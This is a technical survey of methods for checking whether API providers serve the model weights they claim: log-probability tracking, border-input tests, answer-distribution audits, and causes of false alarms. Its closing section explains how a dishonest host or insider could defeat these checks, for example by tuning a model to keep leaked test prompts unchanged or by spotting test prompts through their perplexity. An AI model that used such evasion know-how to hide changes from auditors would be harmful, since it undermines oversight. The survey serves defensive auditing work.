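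Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, so publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't stop a host from changing what it serves. The study included more of these models, but their endpoints also changed more often. The xAI, OpenAI and Azure endpoints had 3 changes in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, or about 0.27 per endpoint per year, while those of the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1.

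No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of them in June and July 2025 about the earliest suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably had nothing to do with the weights. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

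### Why a tie helps when only text comes back

Most endpoints return no log-probabilities. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the model's top choice for the next token.

The theory asks how much one answer reveals about a small change of weights in direction $h$. Let $J_z$ be the table of how fast each logit rises with each weight, $p$ the list of token probabilities, and $\tau$ the temperature. The signal-to-noise ratio is

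$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma(p)\, J_z\, h, \qquad \Sigma(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

When only two tokens have a realistic chance, this becomes much simpler. If the change of weights moves the gap between their logits by $d$, and the leading token has probability $p$, the signal per query is

$$\frac{d^2\, p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

The number of queries needed is inversely proportional to this signal. For false-alarm and miss rates of 5% each, it is about 10.8 divided by the signal, even with the best possible test.

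Lowering the temperature makes $1/\tau^2$ larger, but if one token leads, it also pushes $p$ towards 1, so $p(1-p)$ shrinks. The theorem in the B3IT paper describes what happens as the temperature approaches zero. The signal disappears if one token leads, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, but it grows without limit if two tokens are exactly tied, because $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.25.

The next table shows what happens to the leading token's probability when a change of weights raises its logit by 0.01.

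| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 → 0.5025 | 0.5050 → 0.5075 | 0.7311 → 0.7330 |
| 0.01 | 0.5000 → 0.7311 | 0.8808 → 0.9526 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5000 → 0.99995 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |

At a temperature of 1, detecting the shift at the exact tie would take roughly 430,000 queries. It would take about 43 at a temperature of 0.01 and a handful at 0.001. With a gap of 1 instead of a tie, lowering the temperature hides the change completely.

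The theorem excludes changes along blind directions, which move all the tied logits by the same amount. Chauvin and colleagues show that a random change has zero probability of lying exactly along a blind direction. As with sensitive samples, this result doesn't apply when someone chooses the direction of the change.

### From exact ties to near-ties

If logits could take any value, two of them would almost never be exactly equal, so the realistic case is a prompt with a small gap $g$ between them. As the temperature falls, the signal from such a prompt peaks at roughly $0.44\,d^2/g^2$ when the temperature is about $0.42\,g$, then drops to zero. For a gap of 0.02 and a shift $d$ of 0.01, the best temperature is about 0.008, and the test needs around 100 queries. A near-tie can therefore be very useful, but only if its gap is not much larger than the shift the auditor hopes to detect.

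Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless observed many apparent ties, which they attribute to rounding and to numerical noise during inference. If a host stores its logits in bfloat16, for example, values between 16 and 32 are rounded to multiples of 0.125, so two logits that differ by a few hundredths often become equal.

At a temperature of zero, the software simply takes the highest logit and would normally break an exact tie the same way every time, so rounding alone doesn't explain why the answer varies. The variation must come mostly from numerical noise, which puts one token slightly ahead on some requests and the other on the rest. The noise acts like temperature. Suppose the noise in the gap between the two logits follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. At a tie, shifting the gap by 0.01 raises one token's share from 50% to only 63%, while shifting it by 0.1 raises the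 share to 99.96%. In practice, the noise limits the sensitivity predicted by the theorem. If a host removed the noise altogether, an auditor would find no border inputs at a temperature of zero, though a slightly higher temperature could bring them back.

The field data support this account. If border inputs depended on the weights alone, most of those from one host would also work on another host of the same model, but the overlap was much weaker. Being a border input on one host multiplied the odds of being one on another by only 2.4, compared with 1.07 for hosts of different models. Some of these hosts had probably quantised the model differently, which would also reduce the overlap. Either way, an auditor can use B3IT to compare an endpoint with its own past, but can't use border inputs from the developer's API to check a reseller.

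### Finding border inputs and testing them

To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are evenly tied, three draws produce both 75% of the time and two draws 50%. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three draws need the fewest requests unless over 75% of prompts are border inputs, but the advantage over two is tiny. If 5% of prompts are ties, finding one takes an average of 79.3 requests with three draws and 80 with two. The search is also more likely to find even ties than lopsided ones, since three draws reveal a 90–10 split only 27% of the time.

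After the search, the auditor records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. To check the model later, the auditor sends each input three more times. Based on the theory, the auditor would raise an alarm if the old and new answers to any input contain different sets of tokens, because almost any change to the model should break the tie and leave one token as the only answer.

That rule doesn't work with three draws. When two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same answer in all three draws. With five such prompts, the rule would raise at least one false alarm in 76% of checks.

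In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead average the total variation distance between the old and new answers over the prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the tokens' shares. With an even tie, three new answers give a distance of 1/6 if they are mixed and 1/2 if they are identical. The average is always 0.5 if all five ties have broken, but an unchanged model reaches 0.5 only when all five prompts give three identical answers, about once in a thousand checks.

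### What border inputs detected

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on TinyChange, this time with nine models of up to 9 billion weights, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87, which is good for a method that uses 15 tokens but too low to rely on one check.

The claimed 30-fold saving comes from a comparison with Model Equality Testing at a temperature of zero, which cost $67 a year and scored slightly lower, at 0.88. For about $2.20, Model Equality Testing scored 0.61. These costs exclude the one-time search for border inputs, which cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the field study.

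Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 candidates, and extra reasoning tokens where an endpoint required them, they found at least one on 78% and all five on 69%. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the sample contains few flagship models. In an earlier search, they found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests.

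They monitored 53 endpoints from the earlier search, not the 131, once a day for 23 days. They flagged an endpoint if its average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. This flagged eight endpoints. The changelog of one host, Together AI, confirms one of the changes. On 29 January 2026, the host redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. Two other alarms, for DeepSeek-V3 on other hosts, came around the time Together AI replaced that model with a newer version. The remaining five have no public explanation.

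### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing, the expensive baseline in both of these studies, compares longer answers. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from two services and measures how similar they are, character by character. If both services run the same model, two answers from different services should be about as similar as two from the same one. The maximum mean discrepancy puts this into a formula:

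$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $k$ is the similarity between two answers, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from one service, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the other. The test needs only text and works with any baseline. In the best-known result, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights.

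Tests that compare characters can raise false alarms. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that such a test flagged one host's Mistral model every time. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

The paper's own method requires a local copy of the model. The auditor sends each prompt to the API once and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the local copy. For every token in an answer, the local copy computes that token's rank among all possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so answers with less likely tokens score higher.

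If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.37. When both models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_i$ is the $i$-th lowest percentile. Each prompt is sent to the API only once and can come from real conversations, so the host can't easily recognise the test.

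Zhu and colleagues tested the method on hosts that answer only some requests with an altered model. They scored it by averaging its detection rate over all shares of requests answered by the altered model, from 0% to 100%. Since the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a method no better than chance would score about 0.05.

| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
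| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

With 100 ordinary prompts, the rank-based test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. A single optimised ESF prompt detected 8-bit quantisation of a Mistral-7B model in about half of tests, although the two studies may have used different model versions and quantisation software. Anyone who can run a local copy of the model can also compute ESF prompts, so the main reason to use the rank-based test is that its queries look like normal traffic. The rank-based test was better at detecting hidden system prompts that disable a model's safety training, with scores of at least 0.858. It also detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples.

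*API-TAIL* also scores the API's answers on a local copy, but it allows for the many ways honest hosts can serve the same model. In tests on two model families, it met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints. It needed a few hundred requests to detect a host that answered 10% of them with another model.

### Asking for a random number

A customer who can't run the model can use a trusted API as the baseline. Several recent methods make the comparison using trivial questions. For example, when asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model gives certain numbers much more often than others, and these numbers differ between models.

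Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, asking for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and the like. For a typical question, a model's most common answer made up 71% of its replies. Bruckner measures the difference between two models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their answer distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

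With all 40 combinations of question and language, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors, using a threshold set to make the two error rates equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%. These rates are for telling one model from another, so the method is far too coarse to detect a light edit. In 10 of the survey's 34 cases where two hosts offered the same model, their answers differed enough to cross the threshold for an impostor. The method could not distinguish one flagship endpoint, sold under a proprietary brand, from an open Qwen model.

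Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use similar questions to audit relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. They collect 1,000 answers to each of five multiple-choice questions from a trusted API, usually the developer's own, and later 50 answers to each from the relay. A chi-squared test gives a p-value $p_j$ for each question, and the Cauchy combination test merges them:

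$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12 - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

One revealing question is enough. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

They tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and substituted each one for every other. The evidence of substitution was weakest when Tencent's Hy3 was served in place of GLM-5.3, but the average p-value was still about 0.005. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

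Miao and colleagues report that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for those four models. Because 15 of every 16 test cases were substitutions, accuracy on honest relays has little effect on that figure, and a method that always raised an alarm would score 93.75%. With only ten answers per question, the audit of GLM-5.3 scored 91.5%, which is lower than always raising an alarm would score.

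They can also estimate what share of requests a relay diverts. Suppose the advertised model answers "7" 60% of the time, the substitute 10%, and the relay 45%. The relay is then diverting 30% of requests, provided it chooses them at random. They tested this only in simulations.

*KBF* (2026) audits relays with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It keeps those that the official API answers consistently and, where useful, those that a cheaper model answers differently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. That is too few controls to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

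### What the API has to allow

The table compares these methods. The query counts are for one check of the served model and exclude queries used to collect the baseline.

| Method | Usual baseline | Needs from the API | Queries | Smallest change detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Same endpoint, earlier | Log-probabilities of the first token | 10 | One step of full fine-tuning |
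| B3IT | Same endpoint, earlier | First token, temperature near zero | 15 | One step of full fine-tuning, less reliably |
| Model Equality Testing | Any | Text | 100–250 | 4-bit quantisation |
| Rank-based test | Local copy | Text, known sampling settings | 100 | 4-bit quantisation, light LoRA training |
| Bruckner's questions | Trusted API | One-word answers without prior reasoning | About 120 | Another model |
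| Miao's relay audit | Trusted API | Short answers | 250 | Another model, including siblings |

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Log-probability tracking wouldn't have worked on the rest. Fireworks and Azure returned 5 values, xAI 8, and the others 20. Support also changes over time. Cai and colleagues listed Nebius as returning no log-probabilities in March 2025, but a few months later Chauvin and colleagues included 36 Nebius endpoints in their tracking study. An auditor therefore has to test each endpoint instead of relying on an old list.

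Some services no longer accept requests for a single output token. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. By July 2026, Bruckner found the same minimum at several vendors. All the methods can still be used, but the yearly cost of log-probability tracking would rise from $0.14 to about $1.70 if every answer used all 16 tokens.

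B3IT also depends on the service applying the requested temperature. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than just above it, perhaps because their software treats zero as a special case. Miao's group sampled all 16 of its models at a temperature of 1.0, a common default, so their results don't show whether the newest services accept a value near zero.

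Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the chain varies from one request to the next. The first visible token depends on that chain, so any test that relies on a direct response to a fixed prompt stops working. Bruckner excluded OpenAI's o-series, which doesn't let users turn reasoning off, and some hosts that ignored the setting to turn it off. He also excluded flagship endpoints that charged for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer without showing any reasoning. When a service does return the chain of thought, B3IT can use its first word instead. Amazon Bedrock hid the chain for OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, so B3IT couldn't test them there.

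For a closed model that returns only text and whose reasoning is hidden, these limits rule out log-probability tracking, B3IT, Bruckner's questions and any method that needs a local copy. An auditor can still compare the distribution of final answers, as Miao's group did with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. Their audit distinguishes one released model from another, but they didn't test it on a fine-tuned or quantised copy of the same model.

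## False alarms: why an unchanged model can answer differently

All the checks described so far treat a shift in a model's answers as a sign that someone has changed the model. He and colleagues could guarantee zero false positives for classifiers because they assumed that an unchanged network always gives the same answer to the same input. But a language model behind an API can answer the same prompt differently even when its weights haven't changed.

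Random sampling is the most obvious cause, and the host's temperature and cut-off settings determine how random it is. A system prompt can also change the answer, because the stored answer to a sensitive prompt applies to one exact sequence of tokens, and even a short instruction added in front changes that sequence. A checker can remove most of the sampling randomness by requesting a temperature of zero, but the answers may still vary because computers round when they add, and the rounding can depend on the order of addition.

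### The order of a sum

A computer rounds its result after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \to 100 + 0.4 \to 100, \qquad 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \to 100 + 0.8 \to 101$$

Every logit comes from sums with thousands of terms. The order in which the terms are added depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Different types of GPU often need different kernels, so the same weights can produce slightly different logits on each.

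Even on a single GPU, the order of additions can change because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a kernel can give identical results for batches of the same shape, but the software may split the sums differently when the batch size changes. A prompt's logits can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

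*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways an unchanged model's output can vary. If the server has already processed the start of a prompt, it reuses the stored results and groups the remaining additions differently. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the method for combining their partial sums depends on how much data they send for the batch.

Mixture-of-experts models can magnify these differences. If a model uses eight experts per token and the eighth and ninth have nearly equal router scores, a rounding difference can swap one for the other. The token then passes through different weights, and its logits may change by much more than a rounding error.

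### Why sensitive inputs react to rounding

To a sensitive input, rounding looks like a small change of weights. Let $w_i$ be the weights leading into a neuron, $h_i$ the signals they multiply, and $\delta_i$ the small relative errors that rounding introduces. Then

$$\sum_i w_i h_i (1+\delta_i) = \sum_i \big(w_i(1+\delta_i)\big)\, h_i$$

Because of rounding, the sum a computer gets equals the exact sum for a model with slightly different weights. If an owner searches for inputs whose outputs change with every small weight change, those outputs will also change with rounding. The owner can tell tampering from rounding only by how much the output changes, so the check works if tampering changes it more than rounding does.

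The effect is clearest when two tokens are nearly tied. *Batch-Invariant Kernels* (Chugh) describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero agreed for 102 tokens. At the next position, 992 runs produced one token and 8 produced another. If the noise in the gap between the two logits follows a bell curve, this split means the gap was about 2.4 times the noise's standard deviation. With a gap a tenth as large, the noise would reverse the order about 40% of the time. Ordinary text occasionally contains a near-tie like this, whereas a border input has one at the first token.

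### Measurements at temperature zero

Most published measurements use vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines that run language models on servers. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems changed. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), an 8-billion-weight Qwen model produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of a test with prompts of mixed lengths. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers from the OpenAI API with fixed seeds also diverged, though only at a small number of token positions.

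These figures are mostly for long answers, which can diverge at any token and then stay different. A check that reads only the first token is affected only by a difference there, so its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts should be much lower.

vLLM and SGLang now each have a mode meant to remove the effect of the batch. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these modes and its own engine on two models. The table shows how many of 296 pairs of runs produced bit-identical logits when only the batch differed. The vLLM and SGLang rows all use the FlashAttention 3 attention kernel.

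| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, default | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

A mode that works for one model can thus fail for another. Qin and colleagues also found that when vLLM's batch-invariant mode processed Gemma's prompts in pieces of different sizes, none of the 90 pairs matched. A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes the chosen token, so a black-box checker would detect far fewer differences than the table shows.

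Determinism also slows inference. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang's deterministic mode with a small model on one GPU. For larger models on four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the two engines' deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast kernels but holds constant the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch.

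Requiring determinism for one request can also slow down other customers' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling ten ordinary requests generated 845 tokens a second. Adding an eleventh request that required determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a second.

### Changed behaviour without changed weights

A host's software can also change a model's answers much more than rounding errors do. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic attributes the decline to infrastructure alone, though it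 doesn't say whether the long-input servers held exactly the same weights.

The other two bugs affected the choice of tokens. One occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. The other sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

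An integrity check could have caught any of these, but only by chance. If each query had an independent 16% chance of reaching a wrong server, a five-query check would have reached at least one 58% of the time. If the chance per query were 0.8%, it would have done so 4% of the time. In practice, Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. An auditor who repeated the check from another account might have found nothing and dismissed the first alarm as noise.

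A changed system prompt can also make an unchanged model answer differently. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to its coding tool on 16 April 2026 that limited the length of Claude's replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but two models later scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a fingerprint check through the API would have passed while people using the coding tool got worse answers. The Grok prompts altered in 2025 are another example. To detect this kind of change, a checker has to send queries through the product people use.

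By the definition used here, an alarm over any of these changes is a false positive, because the weights stayed the same.

### What ESF and RESF report

Bai and colleagues tested ESF on unchanged models under four host settings. In three of them, the host sampled only from the top 50 tokens, which are all on ESF's lists, and ESF raised no false alarms. In the fourth, the host could sample from the top 100, and the false-positive rate was 11.2% with one prompt and 2.8% with five.

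Those two figures can't both follow from the paper's own rule, under which an alarm on any one prompt counts as tampering. The first of the five prompts is a random draw from the same pool as the single prompt, so it alone should raise an alarm in about 11.2% of tests. The other four can only add to that. If the prompts behave independently, the rate for five is

$$1 - (1 - 0.112)^5 \approx 45\%$$

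Chance is not a likely explanation. With Bai and colleagues' 500 repetitions, the standard errors are about 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points.

The detection rates in the same table fit the stated rule of counting any alarm, though the false-positive rate doesn't. This suggests that the test with five prompts did not use a stricter rule. For the backdoor in the last three layers, one prompt detected 47.8% of cases and five detected 96.8%. If the prompts were independent, counting any alarm would give 96.1%, while requiring two alarms would give 78%.

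An owner whose host samples beyond the top 50 can expect a false-positive rate of at least 11% with five prompts, and possibly around 45%. Requiring three alarms out of five would lower the rate to about 1% if the prompts are independent, but would cut the detection rate for this backdoor to 46%. Recording longer lists is a better solution, although ESF then detects tampering only if the answer moves further down the ranking.

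Hu and colleagues report RESF's false-positive rates for every model. The last column shows what the rate would be with five independent prompts if an alarm on any one of them were enough to flag the model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | 1 prompt | 5 prompts, reported | 5 prompts, any alarm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.52 | 0.54 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
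| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1.2 |

Nobody else can reproduce the middle column, because the rule for combining five prompts is missing. The single-prompt rates are easier to trust. They are well below the roughly 6% that the two rules together allow, which fits RESF's cautious way of dividing its error budget.

False-positive rates depend on the host's temperature. Hu and colleagues recorded the reference at 0.7, where the false-positive rate in their temperature test was 1.53%. It fell to 0.03% at 0.1 and rose to 2.12% at 1.0. A higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely. Suppose that at 0.7 the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.019 and 0.001, and the owner's list leaves out the third. At 1.0, the third token's probability is about 0.0075. The rule against unlisted tokens covers the first 11 queries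 here, so its chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to 8%.

Hu and colleagues restrict the temperature fit to temperatures at or below the recorded one, so it doesn't help when a host uses a higher temperature. An owner should record the reference at the highest temperature an honest host might use.

Hu and colleagues ran all their experiments with one software library on two H20 GPUs. Neither paper describes a test on a busy server, with another library or on another type of GPU. The published rates therefore mostly measure sampling noise, and the rates on a commercial service could be higher.

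### One check an hour

A customer who wants to catch a change quickly has to check often. With RESF's reported rate of 0.54%, hourly checks would give

$$24 \times 365 \times 0.0054 \approx 47$$

false alarms a year, or about two if the customer checks once a day instead. Five prompts with up to 100 queries each would also add up to nearly 4.4 million queries a year for the hourly schedule.

The alarms may not be spread evenly. A prompt with an unusually large share of its probability outside the recorded list will keep raising alarms, while others never do. A software update by the host could trigger an alarm every hour until the owner makes a new recording.

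### What fewer false alarms cost

The remedy that needs the fewest extra queries is to repeat a failed check at once and report a change only if it fails again. This adds about half a per cent to the number of queries. If the errors are independent, it cuts the 47 false alarms to about one every four years.

Repeating a check to confirm each alarm makes weak tests slower to detect a change. A single RESF prompt detected light LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B 37.9% of the time. With a fresh prompt for each check, an hourly auditor would need fewer than three hours on average to get one alarm, but about seven to get an alarm that the repeat confirms. The auditor would still detect a lasting change, but might miss one that affects only some servers. If 16% of checks reach an altered server, both the check and its repeat reach one only 2.6% of the time.

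Alternatively, the owner can limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole year to 5%. Each of the 8,760 hourly checks can then have a false-alarm probability of only about 0.0006%, which raises the log-likelihood ratio needed for an alarm from $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats to about 12. If each query gives 0.1 nats, as in the earlier example, a check needs about 120 queries instead of 30. With only 30, the owner would miss smaller changes.

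The owner can also carry the evidence over from one check to the next. Let $p_y$ be the reference model's probability for token $y$, and $p'_y$ its probability under a suspected change. After $n$ queries, the accumulated ratio is

$$E_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p'_{y_t}}{p_{y_t}}$$

If the model is unchanged, each factor averages one, so by Ville's inequality the chance of $E_n$ ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. But the owner has to choose $p'$ in advance, perhaps from a few altered copies of the model, and the test may be slow to detect changes unlike those. A long period without changes also drives $E_n$ far below one, so $E_n$ takes longer to reach 20 after a later change. Restarting the product every month limits this delay but adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm each month.

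None of these statistical remedies helps if the reference answers were recorded on the wrong system. An owner who records them on a laboratory GPU may see a persistent mismatch with a host that uses different kernels. Xin and colleagues found that two settings of one attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities, while 18 settings for an expert layer agreed in every bit. They had to measure the outputs to learn which settings changed them.

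The owner should therefore record the reference on the same engine and the same type of GPU, under varying load, and discard prompts whose answers change. If a prompt gives the same answer $n$ times in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that its flip rate is below about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 queries per prompt. The remaining prompts also have wider gaps. If the noise is bell-shaped, a flip rate of 0.1% means a gap of about three standard deviations, and the check will often miss tampering that moves the logits less than that.

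Recording through the live service matches the host's system most closely, but it works only if the host is serving the right model at the time. The owner also has to repeat the recording after each engine or hardware upgrade.

A host could remove most of this work by serving the model deterministically and publishing its configuration. SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even when the temperature is above zero. The checker could then attribute any difference to a change in the weights, the software or the prompt. But the host would have to accept the lower speed and announce every configuration change. Detent, for instance, guarantees identical results only while its tuned settings stay the same, so retuning it for new traffic could set off an alarm.

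## What the check can and cannot do against someone who knows about it

Deterministic serving keeps an honest host from looking dishonest. It doesn't stop a dishonest host from looking honest. The detection rates reported so far rest on three assumptions about the host, or about an insider who controls its servers:

- The host doesn't know the test inputs.
- The host can't distinguish them from other requests.
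- The host answers them with the same model that serves everyone else.

He and colleagues relied on the second assumption when they argued that sensitive samples look too much like common inputs for an attacker to notice. They did not address whether the cloud runs the model honestly, which they said other tools, such as Intel's secure enclaves, could ensure. Their detection rates therefore also depend on the third assumption.

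### When test prompts leak

In the ESF paper, Bai and colleagues tested what happens when the first assumption fails. They randomly split their 500 prompts in half and gave one half to a simulated attacker. The attacker fine-tuned the model's last three layers while trying to keep the answers to the leaked prompts on their lists of allowed tokens. (They call the target "CIFAR10", an image dataset, in the text, but Qwen-2.5-0.5B in the figure caption.) As training progressed, the detection rate for a single leaked prompt fell to 0%, while the rate for a single prompt from the other half fell only slightly.

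Bai and colleagues attribute this result to the variety of the starting texts and their rule for choosing prompts that are far apart. That rule can't explain the single-prompt result, because a single prompt is drawn at random from the pool. More likely, 250 answers constrain only a tiny part of what the weights can do, so the answers to prompts outside the leaked half still change. The owner can therefore publish the method as long as the prompts stay secret.

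A partial leak weakens the check without any visible sign. Suppose half the prompts in the pool have leaked and never reveal the change, while each of the others has an independent 45% chance of revealing it. Five randomly chosen prompts then detect the change 72% of the time, compared with 95% with no leak.

Each check also reveals its prompts to the host. The defence is to use each prompt in only one check, as PublicCheck does with its images. At five prompts per check, ESF's pool lasts for 100 checks, or about four days of hourly checking, and RESF's pool of 100 prompts lasts for 20.

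The owner then has to keep making new prompts. At the speed Hu and colleagues report for RESF on a 7B model, two H20 GPUs make five prompts in about 24 minutes. ESF keeps only one candidate in five, so for Llama-3-8B the same two GPUs would need about two hours per check.

It is harder for an auditor who compares an API with its own past to use each prompt only once, because the baseline consists of the host's earlier answers to the same prompts. Only someone who has the reference model can prepare prompts that the host has never seen.

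### Who should hold the prompts

The trusted third party in ESF and RESF hides the prompts from the host, but not necessarily from an insider at the company that made the prompts. Anyone who can read the prompt file, or log in to the machine that generates it, has the same advantage as the attacker in the leak experiment.

An outside auditor can reduce this risk by generating the prompts independently, starting from random text that nobody at the company has seen. The auditor can then send them from ordinary accounts at unannounced times. Publishing a hash of the prompts and expected answers beforehand would let the auditor prove later that nobody had edited the list.

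Generating the prompts requires the reference weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to give to an outsider because every extra copy could be stolen. The auditor could instead generate the prompts on an isolated machine at the developer's premises and take away only the prompts and answers. The people under suspicion must not administer that machine. The auditor should also check that the hash of the weights on it matches the one recorded at approval, because otherwise an insider could supply altered weights.

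An insider with the reference weights can also make their own sensitive prompts. He et al. found that this backfired for a traffic-sign classifier, and the 250 leaked ESF prompts gave an insider little protection against the prompts that had not leaked. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the insider had many more prompts.

### Prompts that look like test prompts

Single use is no protection if the host can recognise a test prompt the first time it arrives. One measure of how unnatural a prompt looks is its perplexity, which a language model computes from the probability it gives each of the prompt's $n$ tokens:

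$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The next table gives the averages from the ESF and RESF papers.

| Prompts | ESF paper | RESF paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 20 tokens | 20.29 | 21.67 |
| Optimised prompts | 5,578,468 | 5,729 |
| Optimised from real text, with a naturalness term | 65.79 | not tried |
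| Optimised tokens spread through ordinary text | 42.67 | 32.19 |

The original ESF prompts have a perplexity above 150,000, the value a model would have if it considered 150,000 tokens equally likely at every position. Even the RESF prompts have a perplexity hundreds of times that of ordinary text.

To make ESF prompts more natural, Bai and colleagues start from a real piece of text and add a bonus for staying similar to it:

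$$\lVert h(x') \rVert_2 + 0.05\,\mathrm{sim}(x, x')$$

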